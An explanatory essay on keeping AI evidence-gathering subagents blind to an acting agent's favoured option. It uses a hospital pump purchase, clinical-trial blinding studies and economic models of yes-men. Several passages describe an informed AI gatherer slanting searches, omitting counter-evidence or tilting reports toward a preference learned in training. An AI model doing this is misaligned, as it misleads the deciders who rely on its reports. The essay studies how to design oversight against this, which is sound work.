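# Keeping evidence gatherers blind to the action an AI agent proposes

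## What is a blind evidence gatherer?

A blind evidence gatherer is an AI system that researches a decision for another AI system without knowing which option that system prefers. The idea comes from clinical trials, where the person who measures a patient's recovery often does not know whether the patient received the drug or a placebo. Blinding is a remedy for confirmatory search, the habit of looking mainly for evidence that supports a conclusion already reached. Psychologists have documented this habit in people for decades, and researchers have more recently looked for it in AI models.

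Suppose a hospital has to replace its infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a patient's vein at a set rate. It gives the purchase to an AI agent that can read quotes, search the web and place an order. This is the acting agent, because it proposes the purchase and would carry it out. Three suppliers, A, B and C, sell pumps that meet the specification, and after a first look at the prices, B is the agent's favoured option. Before any order is placed, the hospital assigns a second AI system, the evidence gatherer, to research recalls, alarm faults and servicing costs for all three makes. The evidence gatherer works from a brief (its written instructions and questions) and produces a dossier (its full report). A decider, perhaps the head of procurement or another piece of software, reads the dossier and approves or refuses the order.

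The hospital's gatherer is blind if its brief names the three suppliers without mentioning that the agent wants B, and informed if the brief mentions that preference. A blind gatherer must also submit its final dossier before anyone reveals the choice, because it would no longer be blind if it revised the dossier afterwards.

### How an agent searches and hands over work

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. What it produces depends on its context, which Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines as the set of tokens available to the model when it generates text. The hospital agent's context would hold the hospital's instructions, the three quotes, the agent's notes comparing them, and the sentence in which it settled on B. Unless someone removes that sentence, the choice of B will be in the agent's context whenever it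 writes a later search query.

A model becomes an agent when software lets it do things. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) writes that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model writes a request, such as a web search, the software carries it out and adds the result to the context, and the model uses that result to write its next request. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, built a very small research agent with two tools. One takes keywords and returns the titles and snippets of up to three documents, and the other opens a single document in full. In their experiments on confirmation bias, the agent can make up to eight searches and document openings in total before it must answer. An agent on the open web has far more to choose from, but it follows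 the same steps: it words a query, looks over the results, opens some of them and decides whether to go on.

*Before Agents Decide* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2026) borrows two terms from cognitive science to distinguish epistemic actions, which improve the evidence for a later choice, from pragmatic actions, which advance the task itself. A shopping agent takes an epistemic action when it opens another product page and a pragmatic action when it pays. An ordinary agent takes both kinds of action in one context. The hospital's arrangement gives the epistemic work to a separate system that has no proposed purchase to justify.

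Current software allows such a split. An agent can start a subagent, which Willison's *Subagents* describes as a fresh copy of the agent with a new context. The article reprints a brief in which his coding agent asked a subagent to find the code behind a particular display on his website, listed four things to look for, and suggested directories and keywords. The subagent searched and sent back a summary with what the first agent needed to start editing. Such briefs tend to get longer. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports that short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage" led subagents to misread the task or repeat one another's searches. It concludes that a subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. This advice is hard to apply to a blind gatherer because the acting agent normally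 writes the brief, and every line of guidance it adds can convey a preference for B.

How the software starts the second system determines what information passes between the two. According to Anthropic's documentation for developers, an ordinary subagent starts with a fresh context, which contains none of the parent's conversation, and the parent can pass it only the text of the brief. The brief must therefore not reveal the proposed action if the subagent is to be blind. Only the subagent's final message comes back, and the parent may summarise that message in its own reply, so a decider who wants the dossier itself must get it directly from the gatherer. The same software also offers a fork, which starts with a copy of the whole conversation so far. A fork of the purchasing agent would be an informed gatherer even with a neutral brief, because it would also have the notes in favour of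 B.

### Where knowing "B" can bend the research

Psychologists divide confirmation bias into several habits, summarised in *CogBias* (2026), a study of such biases in language models. People test a hypothesis in the cases where it predicts success, read ambiguous evidence in its favour, recall selectively, and, after a decision, look for information that favours the alternative they chose. A language model can show the same pattern without holding convictions. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) defines the bias in models by their behaviour, as a systematic tendency to amplify the framing or presuppositions of a prompt, even misleading ones. Once an evidence gatherer's brief contains the words "the agent proposes B", the agent's preference is part of the prompt and can affect the gatherer's work at four points.

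A gatherer's research starts with how it words its questions. A blind gatherer has no reason to treat the suppliers differently and might search for "infusion pump recall" with each name in turn. An informed one might search for "why hospitals switch to supplier B", which finds hospitals that switched to B and misses those that left. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* compares neutral questions with similarly loaded versions. "Where did fortune cookies originate?" leaves the answer open, whereas "Which province in China did fortune cookies come from?" allows only Chinese provinces as answers. Xiao and Yu bias the question less strongly. They add a seed, which is a suggested answer that the model reads before it starts to search. In the seed, the user believes the answer is a certain person but is not sure, and asks the model to check. Many real briefs would look like this, and they are not neutral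 even though they ask the model to check.

Then the gatherer chooses what to open. A search on B's alarms might return a sales brochure, a magazine comparison and a regulator's notice about an alarm that failed to sound, when the gatherer has only two calls left. If it opens the brochure and the magazine, it never reads the counter-evidence (the evidence against the favoured option), even though the search found it. Xiao and Yu log the documents a search returns separately from those the agent opens, to distinguish this failure from a search that never found the counter-evidence. Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, classify such failures as bias in how a model selects evidence, and argue that earlier studies of language models had mostly examined how a model judges a claim it has already been given.

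Judgement matters too, because much of the evidence on a medical device is ambiguous. The regulator's file may hold a dozen reports of B's pumps delivering too little of a drug, with no finding on whether the pump or the nurse who programmed it was at fault. A gatherer that knows the agent wants B may write "probably user error", but write "possible delivery fault" if the same file has A's name on it. The harm here comes after a successful search, which is why Xiao and Yu also count the wrong answers a model gives after opening a document that contradicts them.

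Finally, someone has to decide when the research is finished and what goes into the report. Liu and colleagues state the standard rule that another epistemic action is justified only while the expected improvement in the later decision outweighs the resources the action uses. Knowing about B can distort this estimate in either direction. If the first few documents favour B, another search may look like a waste, and if they are unfavourable, the gatherer may keep searching for more favourable evidence. The gatherer can also be selective in the dossier. It might include B's failure rate over five years, which is low, but omit the rate for the past year, which is high. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the commentary on the main guideline for reporting randomised trials, warns of the same problem in trials, where analysts who know the treatment groups may select favourable time points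 or outcomes, or drop patients from the analysis.

A dossier distorted in any of these ways can still contain only true statements, so a decider who checks each one may find no errors. Care at a late step also cannot make up for a loss at an early one. For example, an instruction to weigh both sides fairly has no effect on a recall notice that the gatherer never retrieved. Liu and colleagues make the same point about handoffs between agents. A summary may omit a claim's source or hide a disagreement, and the recipient cannot recover that information through further reasoning.

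### The model of the clinical trial

In a randomised trial, chance determines which patients receive the treatment under study and which receive a placebo or other care. Blinding means hiding that assignment from people who could be influenced by knowing it. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* names five such groups: the patients, who may respond more favourably if they know they have the new drug; the staff who care for them; the data collectors, who may repeat a measurement that looks abnormal or encourage a patient during a test; the outcome assessors, who determine whether a patient has had the outcome being studied; and the data analysts. Few trials can blind all five. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial to Assess the Impact of Preoperative Stoma Simulation*, the protocol for a trial with surgical patients, the patients and the researcher who delivers the intervention necessarily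 know who received it. An independent researcher who does not know the assignments assesses the outcomes, and the patients are instructed not to reveal them. Blinding differs from allocation concealment, which hides the next assignment from the person enrolling patients and ends once the assignment is made.

The evidence gatherer most resembles the outcome assessor in a clinical trial, and the acting agent resembles the clinician who chose the treatment and hopes it works. But a trial protocol specifies in advance what the assessor will measure and when, while the gatherer chooses many of its own questions and sources, so it also does part of the work of the data collector and the analyst. This freedom gives bias more ways to enter. It also means that the effects of blinding measured in trials, where unblinded assessors have tended to report larger benefits, don't apply directly to gatherers.

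### What a brief can hide

The assessor and the gatherer also lack different information. An assessor may know which treatment the investigators hope will win, but not which patients received it. The blind gatherer can see whose pump it is reading about, but not which pump the agent has proposed. In both cases, neither can connect the evidence in hand with the hoped-for result.

The hospital could copy the trial more closely by hiding the identity of the options. Someone would remove the suppliers' names from test results and incident reports and call the products pump 1, pump 2 and pump 3, much as the researchers in the stoma trial label their patients group A and group B before the statistician sees the data. This protects against any opinion of the brands that the gatherer's model absorbed in training, which hiding the agent's preference does not. It suits a gatherer that only reads material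 others have collected, but one that has to look up a supplier's recall notices must know the supplier's name.

The brief could also hide the fact that an action is pending. It would ask for a survey of the safety records of infusion pumps without mentioning that a hospital is about to buy some. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* (Monaghan, Agudelo and colleagues, 2021) reprints a table for reporting who knew what in a trial, and in its sample entries the outcome assessors know neither the purpose of the study nor the patients' groups. In the pump example, the gatherer has no order to approve uncritically, but it also cannot fit its research to the hospital's wards or budget. A brief that hides the order can still reveal the preference, for instance by asking for a survey of B's pumps alone.

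Monaghan and colleagues treat blinding as a matter of degree, and a hospital can combine these measures as far as the task allows. To count as blind, a gatherer must only be unaware of the favoured option.

### Blindness and independence

Blindness is about what the gatherer knows and doesn't guarantee that its mistakes are independent of another system's. Two systems err independently if a mistake by one on a given case doesn't change the odds of a mistake by the other. The two ideas are easy to confuse. Teaching slides from UT Austin on AI coding tools compare a model that reviews its own change in the same session, with its earlier choices still in context, to a fresh session that starts from the changed code alone. The slides call the fresh context "useful because it is independent", since it has no sunk cost, no prior approval and no narrative to preserve. Those are good reasons, but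 they only show that the reviewer is blind to the builder's account of the change, not whether a second session of the same model would notice a bug that the first one overlooked.

In the pump case, suppose B's manufacturer changed its name two years ago and the regulator filed a serious recall under the old name. The purchasing agent searches under the new name, finds nothing and counts B as safe. A blind gatherer built on the same model doesn't know that anyone prefers B, but it may well search the same way and report the same clean record. The blinding would have worked, but the dossier would still repeat the agent's mistake, which is an example of correlated errors. Now suppose the hospital gives the job to one of its own biomedical engineers and tells her that the agent wants B. She is an informed gatherer and may go easier on B than she should, but she has serviced these pumps for years,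 remembers the old name and finds the recall.

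## When should hiding the favoured option help, in theory?

Hiding the favoured option protects a decision only if the gatherer, knowing that option, would mislead the decider. That depends heavily on how much of the research the decider can see. For example, suppose B's pump is equally likely to be good or bad. Each source about it is favourable with probability 0.6 if the pump is good and 0.4 if it is bad, and the sources err independently. The gatherer reads ten sources and passes on three favourable ones.

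Suppose a decider assumes that these are three random sources. If the pump is good, the chance that all three are favourable is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. If it is bad, the chance is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064. Good and bad pumps were equally likely at the start, so the decider can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given evidence, to calculate the probability of a good pump as 0.216 / (0.216 + 0.064) = 0.77.

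But the gatherer would have sent the same dossier whenever at least three of its ten sources were favourable, so a decider who knows this needs the probability of that event. It equals 1 minus the chances of finding none, one or two. There are 45 ways to pick two sources out of ten, and for a good pump each has probability 0.6² × 0.4⁸, so the chance of exactly two favourable sources is 0.0106. The chances of one and none are 0.0016 and 0.0001. The three sum to 0.012, so a good pump yields the dossier with probability 0.988. For a bad pump the same three chances are 0.1209, 0.0403 and 0.0060, which sum to 0.167, so it yields the dossier with probability 0.833. The decider should therefore put the probability that the pump is good at 0.988 / (0.988 + 0.833) = 0.54, barely higher than before reading the dossier.

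The gap matters for decisions. Suppose the decider approves any pump that seems at least 75 per cent likely to be good. With three random sources, it would approve 6 per cent of bad pumps. With three selected sources that it takes for random ones, its rate of false acceptance (approval of an action that is wrong) rises to 83 per cent. The damage grows with the number of sources the gatherer had to choose from:

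| Sources read | Chance of at least three favourable, good pump | Chance of at least three favourable, bad pump | Correct belief that the pump is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.216 | 0.064 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 0.683 | 0.317 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.988 | 0.833 | 0.54 |
| 20 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.50 |

*Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) summarises a 1986 model by Milgrom and Roberts that distinguishes these two deciders. A "sophisticated" decider draws conclusions from what an informant may have concealed, while an "unsophisticated" one learns only from what it receives. The sophisticated decider avoids being deceived but doesn't recover the missing information. If the gatherer had reported all ten sources, the correct belief could have been anywhere from 0.16 (three favourable, seven unfavourable) to 0.98 (all ten favourable). With a belief of 0.54, the decider can't tell these cases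 apart.

A blind gatherer may also shorten its dossier to three sources, but it has no reason to pick the three that favour B. If its choice doesn't depend on what the sources conclude, the simple reading of 0.77 is correct again.

### Stopping early

An informed gatherer might also stop searching as soon as the evidence looks good for B. This does not cause the same harm if the gatherer reports every source it has read.

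Suppose the gatherer stops once favourable sources outnumber unfavourable ones by two. It reads a favourable source, an unfavourable one and two more favourable ones. A good pump produces this sequence with probability 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.0864, and a bad pump with probability 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.0384. The correct probability that the pump is good is 0.0864 / (0.0864 + 0.0384) = 0.69. It would also be 0.69 if the gatherer had planned to read exactly four sources and found three favourable. The unfavourable source could then have come in any of four places, which makes both probabilities four times as large and leaves their ratio unchanged. The decision to stop doesn't affect the correct belief because it depended only on results that the decider can also see.

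Counting cases gives the same answer. If the gatherer could search forever, it would eventually reach a lead of two for every good pump. For a bad pump, the chance of ever reaching that lead is (0.4 / 0.6)², or 0.44, by a standard result on random walks. Good pumps therefore account for 1 / (1 + 0.44) = 0.69 of the dossiers that end with a lead of two.

Early stopping still leaves the decider with less evidence than a longer search would, though the decider can see how little there is and ask for more. The argument also fails if the gatherer stopped because of something it left out. For example, if the gatherer saw a recall notice in the search results and stopped to avoid opening it, the four sources it reported would overstate the case for B.

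### What a full search log can correct

These results suggest that, instead of blinding the gatherer, one could tell it about B and require a complete log of its queries, the results they returned, the documents it opened and how it interpreted each one. Such a log would address some of the four points at which knowing B can bias the research much better than others.

The gatherer's log is most useful for correcting selective stopping and reporting, because the decider can restore the omitted sources, count them and ignore the gatherer's choice of highlights. It only partly corrects selective opening. The log can show that a regulator's notice came up and wasn't opened, but until someone opens it, the decider knows only that evidence is missing.

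Even a complete log can contain biased judgements. Suppose the informed gatherer reads half of all unfavourable documents about B as favourable. Its labels would then be favourable with probability 0.8 for a good pump and 0.7 for a bad one. If the log contains seven favourable labels and three unfavourable, a decider who applies the original probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 would calculate a 0.84 probability that B is good. The correct odds are (0.8 / 0.7)⁷ × (0.2 / 0.3)³ = 0.75 to 1, or a probability of 0.43, because a bad pump would average seven favourable labels out of ten. The decider can correct this only by having the documents reread, preferably by someone who doesn't know that B is favoured, which would repeat much of the gatherer's work.

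The log is least useful for correcting bias in how queries are worded. A careful decider can see that a logged query such as "why hospitals switch to supplier B" was loaded, but the log can't contain the documents that a neutral query would have found. Suppose the loaded query returns a favourable document with probability 0.9 for a good pump and 0.8 for a bad one. If all ten documents are favourable, the decider's belief that the pump is good should be 0.76, but a decider who used the original figures would arrive at 0.98. In practice nobody knows the probabilities for the loaded query, so the decider has to run new searches.

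In theory, blinding should help most where the gatherer words its queries and interprets ambiguous documents. It should do less to keep reporting honest if the decider has a complete log and time to use it, and much more if the decider reads only the dossier.

### Why an investigator would lean towards the boss

The calculation assumes that an informed gatherer favours B. Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) offers one explanation of why a human investigator might do so. In his model, a firm needs to motivate a worker to make an effort and evaluates the work subjectively, which gives the worker an incentive to conform to the supervisor's opinion.

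*Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, explains the mechanism. A boss wants to estimate a number. An employee can measure it, and more work makes the measurement more accurate. The boss has a rougher estimate, and nobody will learn the true figure, so he can reward the employee only for coming close to his estimate. In the hospital example, the number might be the yearly failure rate of B's pumps. Suppose the boss guesses 4 per cent and an engineer's tests point to 6. If she doesn't know his guess, her best way to match it is to report her own estimate, since both are estimates of the same true rate. Once she learns that he thinks 4, she earns most by reporting 4 and no longer needs to test the pumps.

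Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better to drop incentive pay entirely to keep its workers honest, and that the urge to conform is likely to make decision-making more centralised. The blog post's conclusion, that the boss in this model should hide his opinion until the last possible moment, is closer to blinding. According to the post, real bosses with yes-men usually do the opposite, perhaps because they want to show dominance or look good to their own superiors.

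Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) reply in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that, even in this setting, an optimally designed contract can obtain both full effort and truthful reports. If they are right, better-designed rewards would make it unnecessary to hide the boss's opinion.

De Bettignies and Zabojnik (2013), in *Information Sharing and Incentives in Organizations*, find that concealment can help even when the worker has no motive to please the manager with a false report. In their model, the worker investigates a project and benefits if it goes ahead, which happens only if the manager's final estimate is close enough to the truth. If she shares what she already knows, his own work makes less difference to the outcome, and he may put in less effort. But sharing also directs his search and spares him from rediscovering what she knows. The manager should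 therefore conceal her information when it would do little to make his search easier, and share it when it would help a lot. Concealment has a further drawback in this model, because the worker suspects that a manager who claims to know nothing may be hiding something, and he holds back some effort as a result.

### Opposed investigators and dissenting advisers

These models deal with what to tell a single investigator. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) argues for replacing one neutral investigator with two who have opposed tasks, like a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. As Beniers and colleagues restate it, the argument is about the motive to search, and it doesn't require either side to be more honest than a neutral investigator.

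Suppose the hospital can replace its pumps early, postpone the purchase or keep to its schedule. There may be evidence for early replacement and, independently, evidence for postponement. If the investigators find both kinds or neither, the hospital keeps to its schedule. Nobody could verify the evidence well enough to enforce a contract that pays for it, so the hospital has to tie pay to the decision. This gives a single investigator little reason to look for both kinds. Once she has found evidence for early replacement, also finding evidence for postponement would return the hospital to its schedule, and she would be paid as if she had found nothing.

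Paying one investigator to search twice can cost the hospital more than paying two advocates to search once each. Suppose each search costs the searcher 1 and succeeds with probability 0.3, and the hospital pays the investigator only if the schedule changes. One search leads to a change with probability 0.3. Two searches do so with probability 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, because two successes cancel out. The second search adds only 0.12, so the payment must be at least 1 / 0.12 = 8.33 to make it worthwhile, and the hospital pays 0.42 × 8.33 = 3.5 on average. If two advocates search instead, each paid only if the decision goes their way, each wins with probability 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 and needs a payment of 1 / 0.21 = 4.76. The hospital then pays each advocate 1 on average, or 2 for the pair. If each search succeeds half the time, a single investigator's second search doesn't make a change more likely,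 so no payment of this kind can persuade her to do it.

Beniers and colleagues add that when one advocate finds evidence early, the other can at best restore the status quo, and will give up unless the contract rewards that too. If the advocates search in turn, the employer can set the second one's reward after seeing what the first found. The employer then pays less overall, but the decision is slower or the search less complete.

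*Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) finds a related benefit in having a single adviser who disagrees with the decider. Both want the decision to match the facts, and each suffers a loss equal to the square of the error. They differ only in what they expect the facts to be, and each knows the other's opinion. The adviser chooses how hard to search and bears the burden of that effort, which the decider can't observe. A successful search gives the adviser a noisy finding, which he can withhold but not falsify.

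An adviser who disagrees with the decider has an extra reason to search, because he expects the evidence to move the decider towards his own opinion. Suppose the initial uncertainty and the noise in the finding both have a variance of 1, so that each person gives equal weight to the finding and to their earlier opinion. The finding reduces the remaining variance from 1 to 0.5, a gain of 0.5 for any adviser. An adviser whose opinion is 1 unit from the decider's also expects the finding to cut their disagreement to 0.5, which with squared losses adds a gain of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. His total gain from searching is 1.25, two and a half times that of an adviser who agrees with the decider.

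This figure assumes that everyone sees the finding. When only the adviser sees it, he withholds some findings that count against his opinion. The decider allows for this and treats an empty report as a sign of bad news for the adviser's view, which gives the adviser another reason to come back with evidence. Che and Kartik prove that if effort is fixed, the like-minded adviser is best, since he hides nothing. If the adviser chooses his own effort, a small difference of opinion is better than none, because it causes very little withholding and a comparatively large increase in search.

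### What carries over to an AI gatherer

An AI gatherer has no wage or career, so none of these incentives applies to it directly, but training may have a similar effect. Developers adjust a model towards answers that score well. If human raters score an answer partly by how well it fits their own opinion, they are in the position of Prendergast's boss, who compares a report with his private estimate because he has nothing better. Training would then favour a model that infers the user's opinion from the prompt and slants its reports towards that opinion. The model would keep doing this in a hospital that offers it no reward, and the hospital could not correct it through the brief. A remedy in the spirit of Ewerhart and Schmitz would have to change the training itself, for example by scoring answers against verified facts.

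On this account, a blind gatherer should report more honestly than an informed one, and the difference should be largest on questions that raters found hard to check. Experiments on AI search agents can test whether a suggested answer shifts the search. The account depends on whose opinion the gatherer learned to follow. In Prendergast's model, the boss holds the opinion and gives the reward, whereas in the hospital, the acting agent favours B and a separate decider judges the dossier. A model trained to agree with the people who instruct it might go along with any preference in its brief, or only with one that seems to be the decider's.

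The arguments about effort apply less well to AI gatherers. A person's effort is hard to observe, but software can log every search an AI gatherer runs and every document it opens, and its instructions can require twenty searches on each supplier. De Bettignies and Zabojnik note that if effort were verifiable, the manager would always share her information and specify how hard the worker should try. Their model therefore gives little reason to blind a gatherer whose work is fully logged, and it would support sharing the acting agent's evidence, which can direct the search. However, the number of searches measures only part of the effort, since twenty careless searches may find less than five good ones.

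In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, the blind gatherer corresponds to the single neutral investigator. Blinding removes any pull towards B but gives the gatherer no reason to keep looking once the evidence points one way. If training has rewarded clear conclusions over mixed ones, their model predicts that a blind gatherer will tend to stop once it has built a case for one supplier, whichever that is, and that two gatherers, each assigned to build the case for a different supplier, would find more.

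Che and Kartik's model implies a similar trade-off. A gatherer that doesn't know what the decider thinks has no opinion to argue against, so it should withhold less but may also search less. If the brief fixes the amount of searching, their result for fixed effort applies, and the blind gatherer is the better choice because it has no disagreement to press. Telling an informed gatherer to argue against B may not restore the extra searching that disagreement produces. Che and Kartik distinguish an adviser who believes the decider is wrong from one who merely wants a different decision, and only the first expects the evidence to persuade the decider. An AI told to oppose B has a side to argue but may not expect the facts to support it.

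## What has blinding achieved in human research and clinical trials?

If the theory is right, people who know which answer somebody wants should search and judge differently from people who don't. Psychologists and accounting researchers have tested this on people searching for information, and medical researchers have tested it on people assessing patients in clinical trials. The search experiments are closer to an evidence gatherer's work, but the trials provide far more data on the effect of hiding the desired answer.

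### Searching after a choice

In the usual experiment on selective search, participants make a preliminary decision, then choose articles to read before making a final decision. Each article's title or summary shows whether it supports or opposes the preliminary decision. Participants choose from equal numbers of supporting and opposing articles, and researchers measure bias by how many more supporting than opposing articles they pick.

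Most experimenters had shown participants the full list of articles at once, but real searches rarely start with such a list. In *Confirmation Bias in Sequential Information Search After Preliminary Decisions* (2001), Jonas, Schulz-Hardt, Frey and Thelen reported four experiments on this difference. In the first, some participants saw the articles one at a time and read their choices as they went. They preferred articles that supported their preliminary decision even more strongly than participants who chose from a full list. The second experiment found that the bias grew because people saw the articles one at a time, not because they read them along the way. The last two found that seeing articles one at a time increased the bias by making people focus more on their own decision and become more committed to it.

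The hospital's purchasing agent, which has already settled on B, also sees only a few results at a time. A full list might help if the agent responds as people do, but nobody has a complete list of the web pages about infusion pumps.

*Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart et al., 2009) pooled 91 studies of selective search, with nearly 8,000 participants. On average, participants preferred information that supported their view by 0.36 standard deviations, and they were about twice as likely to choose it as opposing information. The preference was weaker among people who held their view without much conviction. It reversed when opposing information would help participants reach a goal, as it would for someone preparing for a debate. The bias therefore depends on why someone is searching, and a searcher with no decision to defend should show less of it.

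### Searching for a client

An informed gatherer has been told that the agent proposes B, but didn't choose B itself. A tax adviser similarly knows which answer a client hopes for. The adviser searches past court decisions for similar cases, estimates whether a court would accept the client's position, and recommends whether to take it.

*The Influence of Client Preferences on Tax Professionals' Search for Judicial Precedents* (Cloyd and Spilker, 1999) reports experiments in which tax professionals concentrated on cases that had ended the way the client wanted. The slanted search made them too confident that the client's position would hold up, so they recommended it too readily, even though a client gains little from an optimistic forecast that a court later proves wrong. An adviser, like an evidence gatherer, can honestly report every source accurately and still mislead if the search was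 slanted.

Kadous, Magro and Spilker asked in 2008 whether the effect persists when practice risk is high, meaning that bad advice could lose the adviser money or damage the adviser's reputation. Like debaters, advisers facing this risk have their own reason to look for unfavourable cases. An AI gatherer has no licence or clients to lose, so its position is closer to the ordinary case that Cloyd and Spilker studied.

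### Answering to someone whose views are unknown

Philip Tetlock's 1983 paper *Accountability and Complexity of Thought* comes close to testing what happens when the preference is hidden. He asked people for their thoughts on contested political issues. Some expected to justify their opinions to a liberal, some to a conservative, and some to a person whose views they didn't know. Others answered in confidence. Participants who knew the listener's views shifted their stated opinions towards those views. Those who didn't know the listener's views reasoned in a more complex way, considering several sides of an issue and weighing them against one another.

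People seem to need both an audience whose preference they don't know and the prospect of scrutiny to think carefully. The participants who answered confidentially also had nobody's opinion to match, but they expected no questions, and their reasoning was less complex. This fits the worry from Dewatripont and Tirole's model that a neutral investigator has no incentive to favour either side but also little reason to keep working. The hospital could tell its blind gatherer that an expert will question the dossier, although a language model may not respond to that warning as a person would. Tetlock's participants also worked from what they already knew, so his experiment provides no direct evidence about what they would have looked up.

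### Two assessors for the same patient

Medical researchers measure observer bias, the tendency of assessors to see the result they hope for or expect, most simply by comparing trials that blinded their assessors with trials that didn't. One review of strength training for older adults found an average benefit of 0.88 standard deviations in 54 trials with unblinded assessors, but only 0.23 in 19 trials with blinded ones.

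That gap need not come from the assessors. An unblinded trial's result reflects the treatment's true effect on its patients, the assessors' bias, and any other flaws in the trial, so the difference between two trials' results can come from any of these. Flaws also tend to occur together. In *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020) examined 1,153 trials and found that those with blinded assessors had three times the odds of having properly concealed which treatment the next patient would get. A trial without blinded assessors may therefore exaggerate a benefit because of how it enrolled its patients.

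A few trials have had both a blinded and an unblinded assessor examine the same patients. Because the patients, the treatment and the randomisation are identical, any difference between the two assessors' results should mostly be the effect of knowing who received the treatment.

The comparison fails if the blinded assessor learns which treatment the patient received, so the researchers who collected such trials excluded any in which the assessors could see each other's results or the blinding had clearly failed, for instance because a ceramic implant was visible on the X-ray. To keep their own expectations from influencing how they rated a trial's methods, they first blanked out every passage in the published report that compared the two assessors' results.

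### What the unblinded assessors changed

*Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues) analysed 21 trials with 4,391 patients. The outcomes were yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a wound had healed, and most were subjective. For each trial, the researchers calculated two odds ratios, one from each assessor's judgements. The odds of failure are the number of patients who did not recover divided by the number who did. The odds ratio is the treated group's odds divided by the control group's, so a ratio below 1 favours the treatment.

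They then divided the unblinded odds ratio by the blinded one. The average result was 0.64, so the unblinded assessors made the odds ratios look 36 per cent more favourable. Suppose a wound dressing is useless, and a blinded assessor finds 50 unhealed wounds among 100 treated patients and 50 among 100 controls, which gives an odds ratio of 1. An unblinded assessor with the average bias, who also found 50 unhealed wounds among the controls, would find only 39 in the treated group. The odds ratio would be 39/61, or 0.64, and the dressing would seem to work.

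The unblinded assessors were more lenient than the blinded ones with all patients, especially the treated patients. They recorded 18 per cent fewer failures in the control groups and 35 per cent fewer in the treatment groups.

Very few misjudged patients were needed to produce this bias. In the median trial, reclassifying 3 per cent of the patients would have removed it. In one trial on multiple sclerosis, changing the verdict on 2 of 140 patients would have been enough. The two assessors agreed on 78 per cent of patients in the median trial, and many of their disagreements must have cancelled out. Someone who checked a few of the unblinded verdicts at random would probably have noticed nothing wrong.

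The same group pooled 16 trials with 2,854 patients in *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2013). These trials scored patients on a scale, such as one for the severity of Parkinson's disease. Because the scales differed, the group expressed each benefit in standard deviations, a measure of how widely patients' scores are spread. On average, unblinded assessors reported a benefit 0.23 standard deviations larger than blinded assessors did. On a scale with a standard deviation of 10 points, blinded assessors would have reported an average benefit of 3.4 points and unblinded assessors 5.7, which is 68 per cent more.

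The largest difference came from a trial of a filler for facial wrinkles. Three blinded investigators who rated photographs found a benefit of 0.47 standard deviations, while the investigators who had given the injections rated the patients in person and found a benefit of 1.57. Earlier work had shown that observers generally agree on this wrinkle scale. Training observers to agree is therefore no substitute for blinding, because observers who hope for the same result can make the same error.

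Other trials record how long patients go before an event, such as a worsening of their disease. The usual measure is the hazard ratio, which compares how fast the event occurs in the two groups among patients who haven't yet had it. *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2014) again compared blinded with unblinded assessors. On average, the unblinded assessors' hazard ratios were 0.73 times the blinded assessors' (95 per cent interval 0.57 to 0.93), according to *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (Page, Higgins and colleagues, 2016). If blinded assessors found that the event occurred in the treated group at 80 per cent of the control group's rate, unblinded assessors with this average bias would find 58 per cent.

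These comparisons are strong but not perfect. In the wrinkle trial, the two assessments also differed in method, since one used the patient's face and the other a photograph. Hróbjartsson and colleagues checked whether such differences mattered. The average gap was −0.30 in the ten trials where the assessors used different procedures, and −0.09, with an interval that included zero, in the six where they used the same procedure. The groups are small and their intervals overlap, so chance could explain the contrast, but some of the measured bias may come from the method of assessment.

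The bias also varied widely between trials. In the review of yes-or-no outcomes, the ratio ranged from 0.02 in one trial to 14.4 in another, where unblinded assessors rated the experimental treatment much less favourably than blinded assessors did. Hróbjartsson and colleagues suggest that some assessors were neutral while others had strong hopes, and the later review adds that conscientious assessors may overcorrect for a bias they expect in themselves. They advise against using the average as a correction factor, because nobody can safely predict the size or direction of the bias in a particular trial.

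### Evidence that blinding makes little difference

Comparisons between trials show much less benefit from blinding. Page and colleagues combined earlier studies of this kind and found an average ratio of odds ratios of 1.01 for unblinded compared with blinded assessors, which is practically no difference. This average covers both subjective outcomes and objective ones, such as automated laboratory results, which an assessor's hopes can hardly affect. It could therefore hide a real bias in the subjective outcomes.

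Moustgaard and colleagues dealt with that problem in a study known as MetaBLIND, which drew on reviews published by Cochrane, an organisation that collects and pools medical trials. Its main analysis of assessor blinding covered only subjective outcomes. It compared blinded and unblinded trials of the same treatment, using 397 trials in 46 groups, and averaged the differences. The ratio was 1.01, a separate result that matches the one in Page's review. The bias also did not grow as outcomes became more subjective. The ratio rose from 0.94 for the least subjective outcomes to 1.05 for the middle group and 1.10 for the most subjective, which is the opposite of what observer bias would produce, though the intervals are wide. MetaBLIND also found no clear effect of blinding patients or the staff who treated them.

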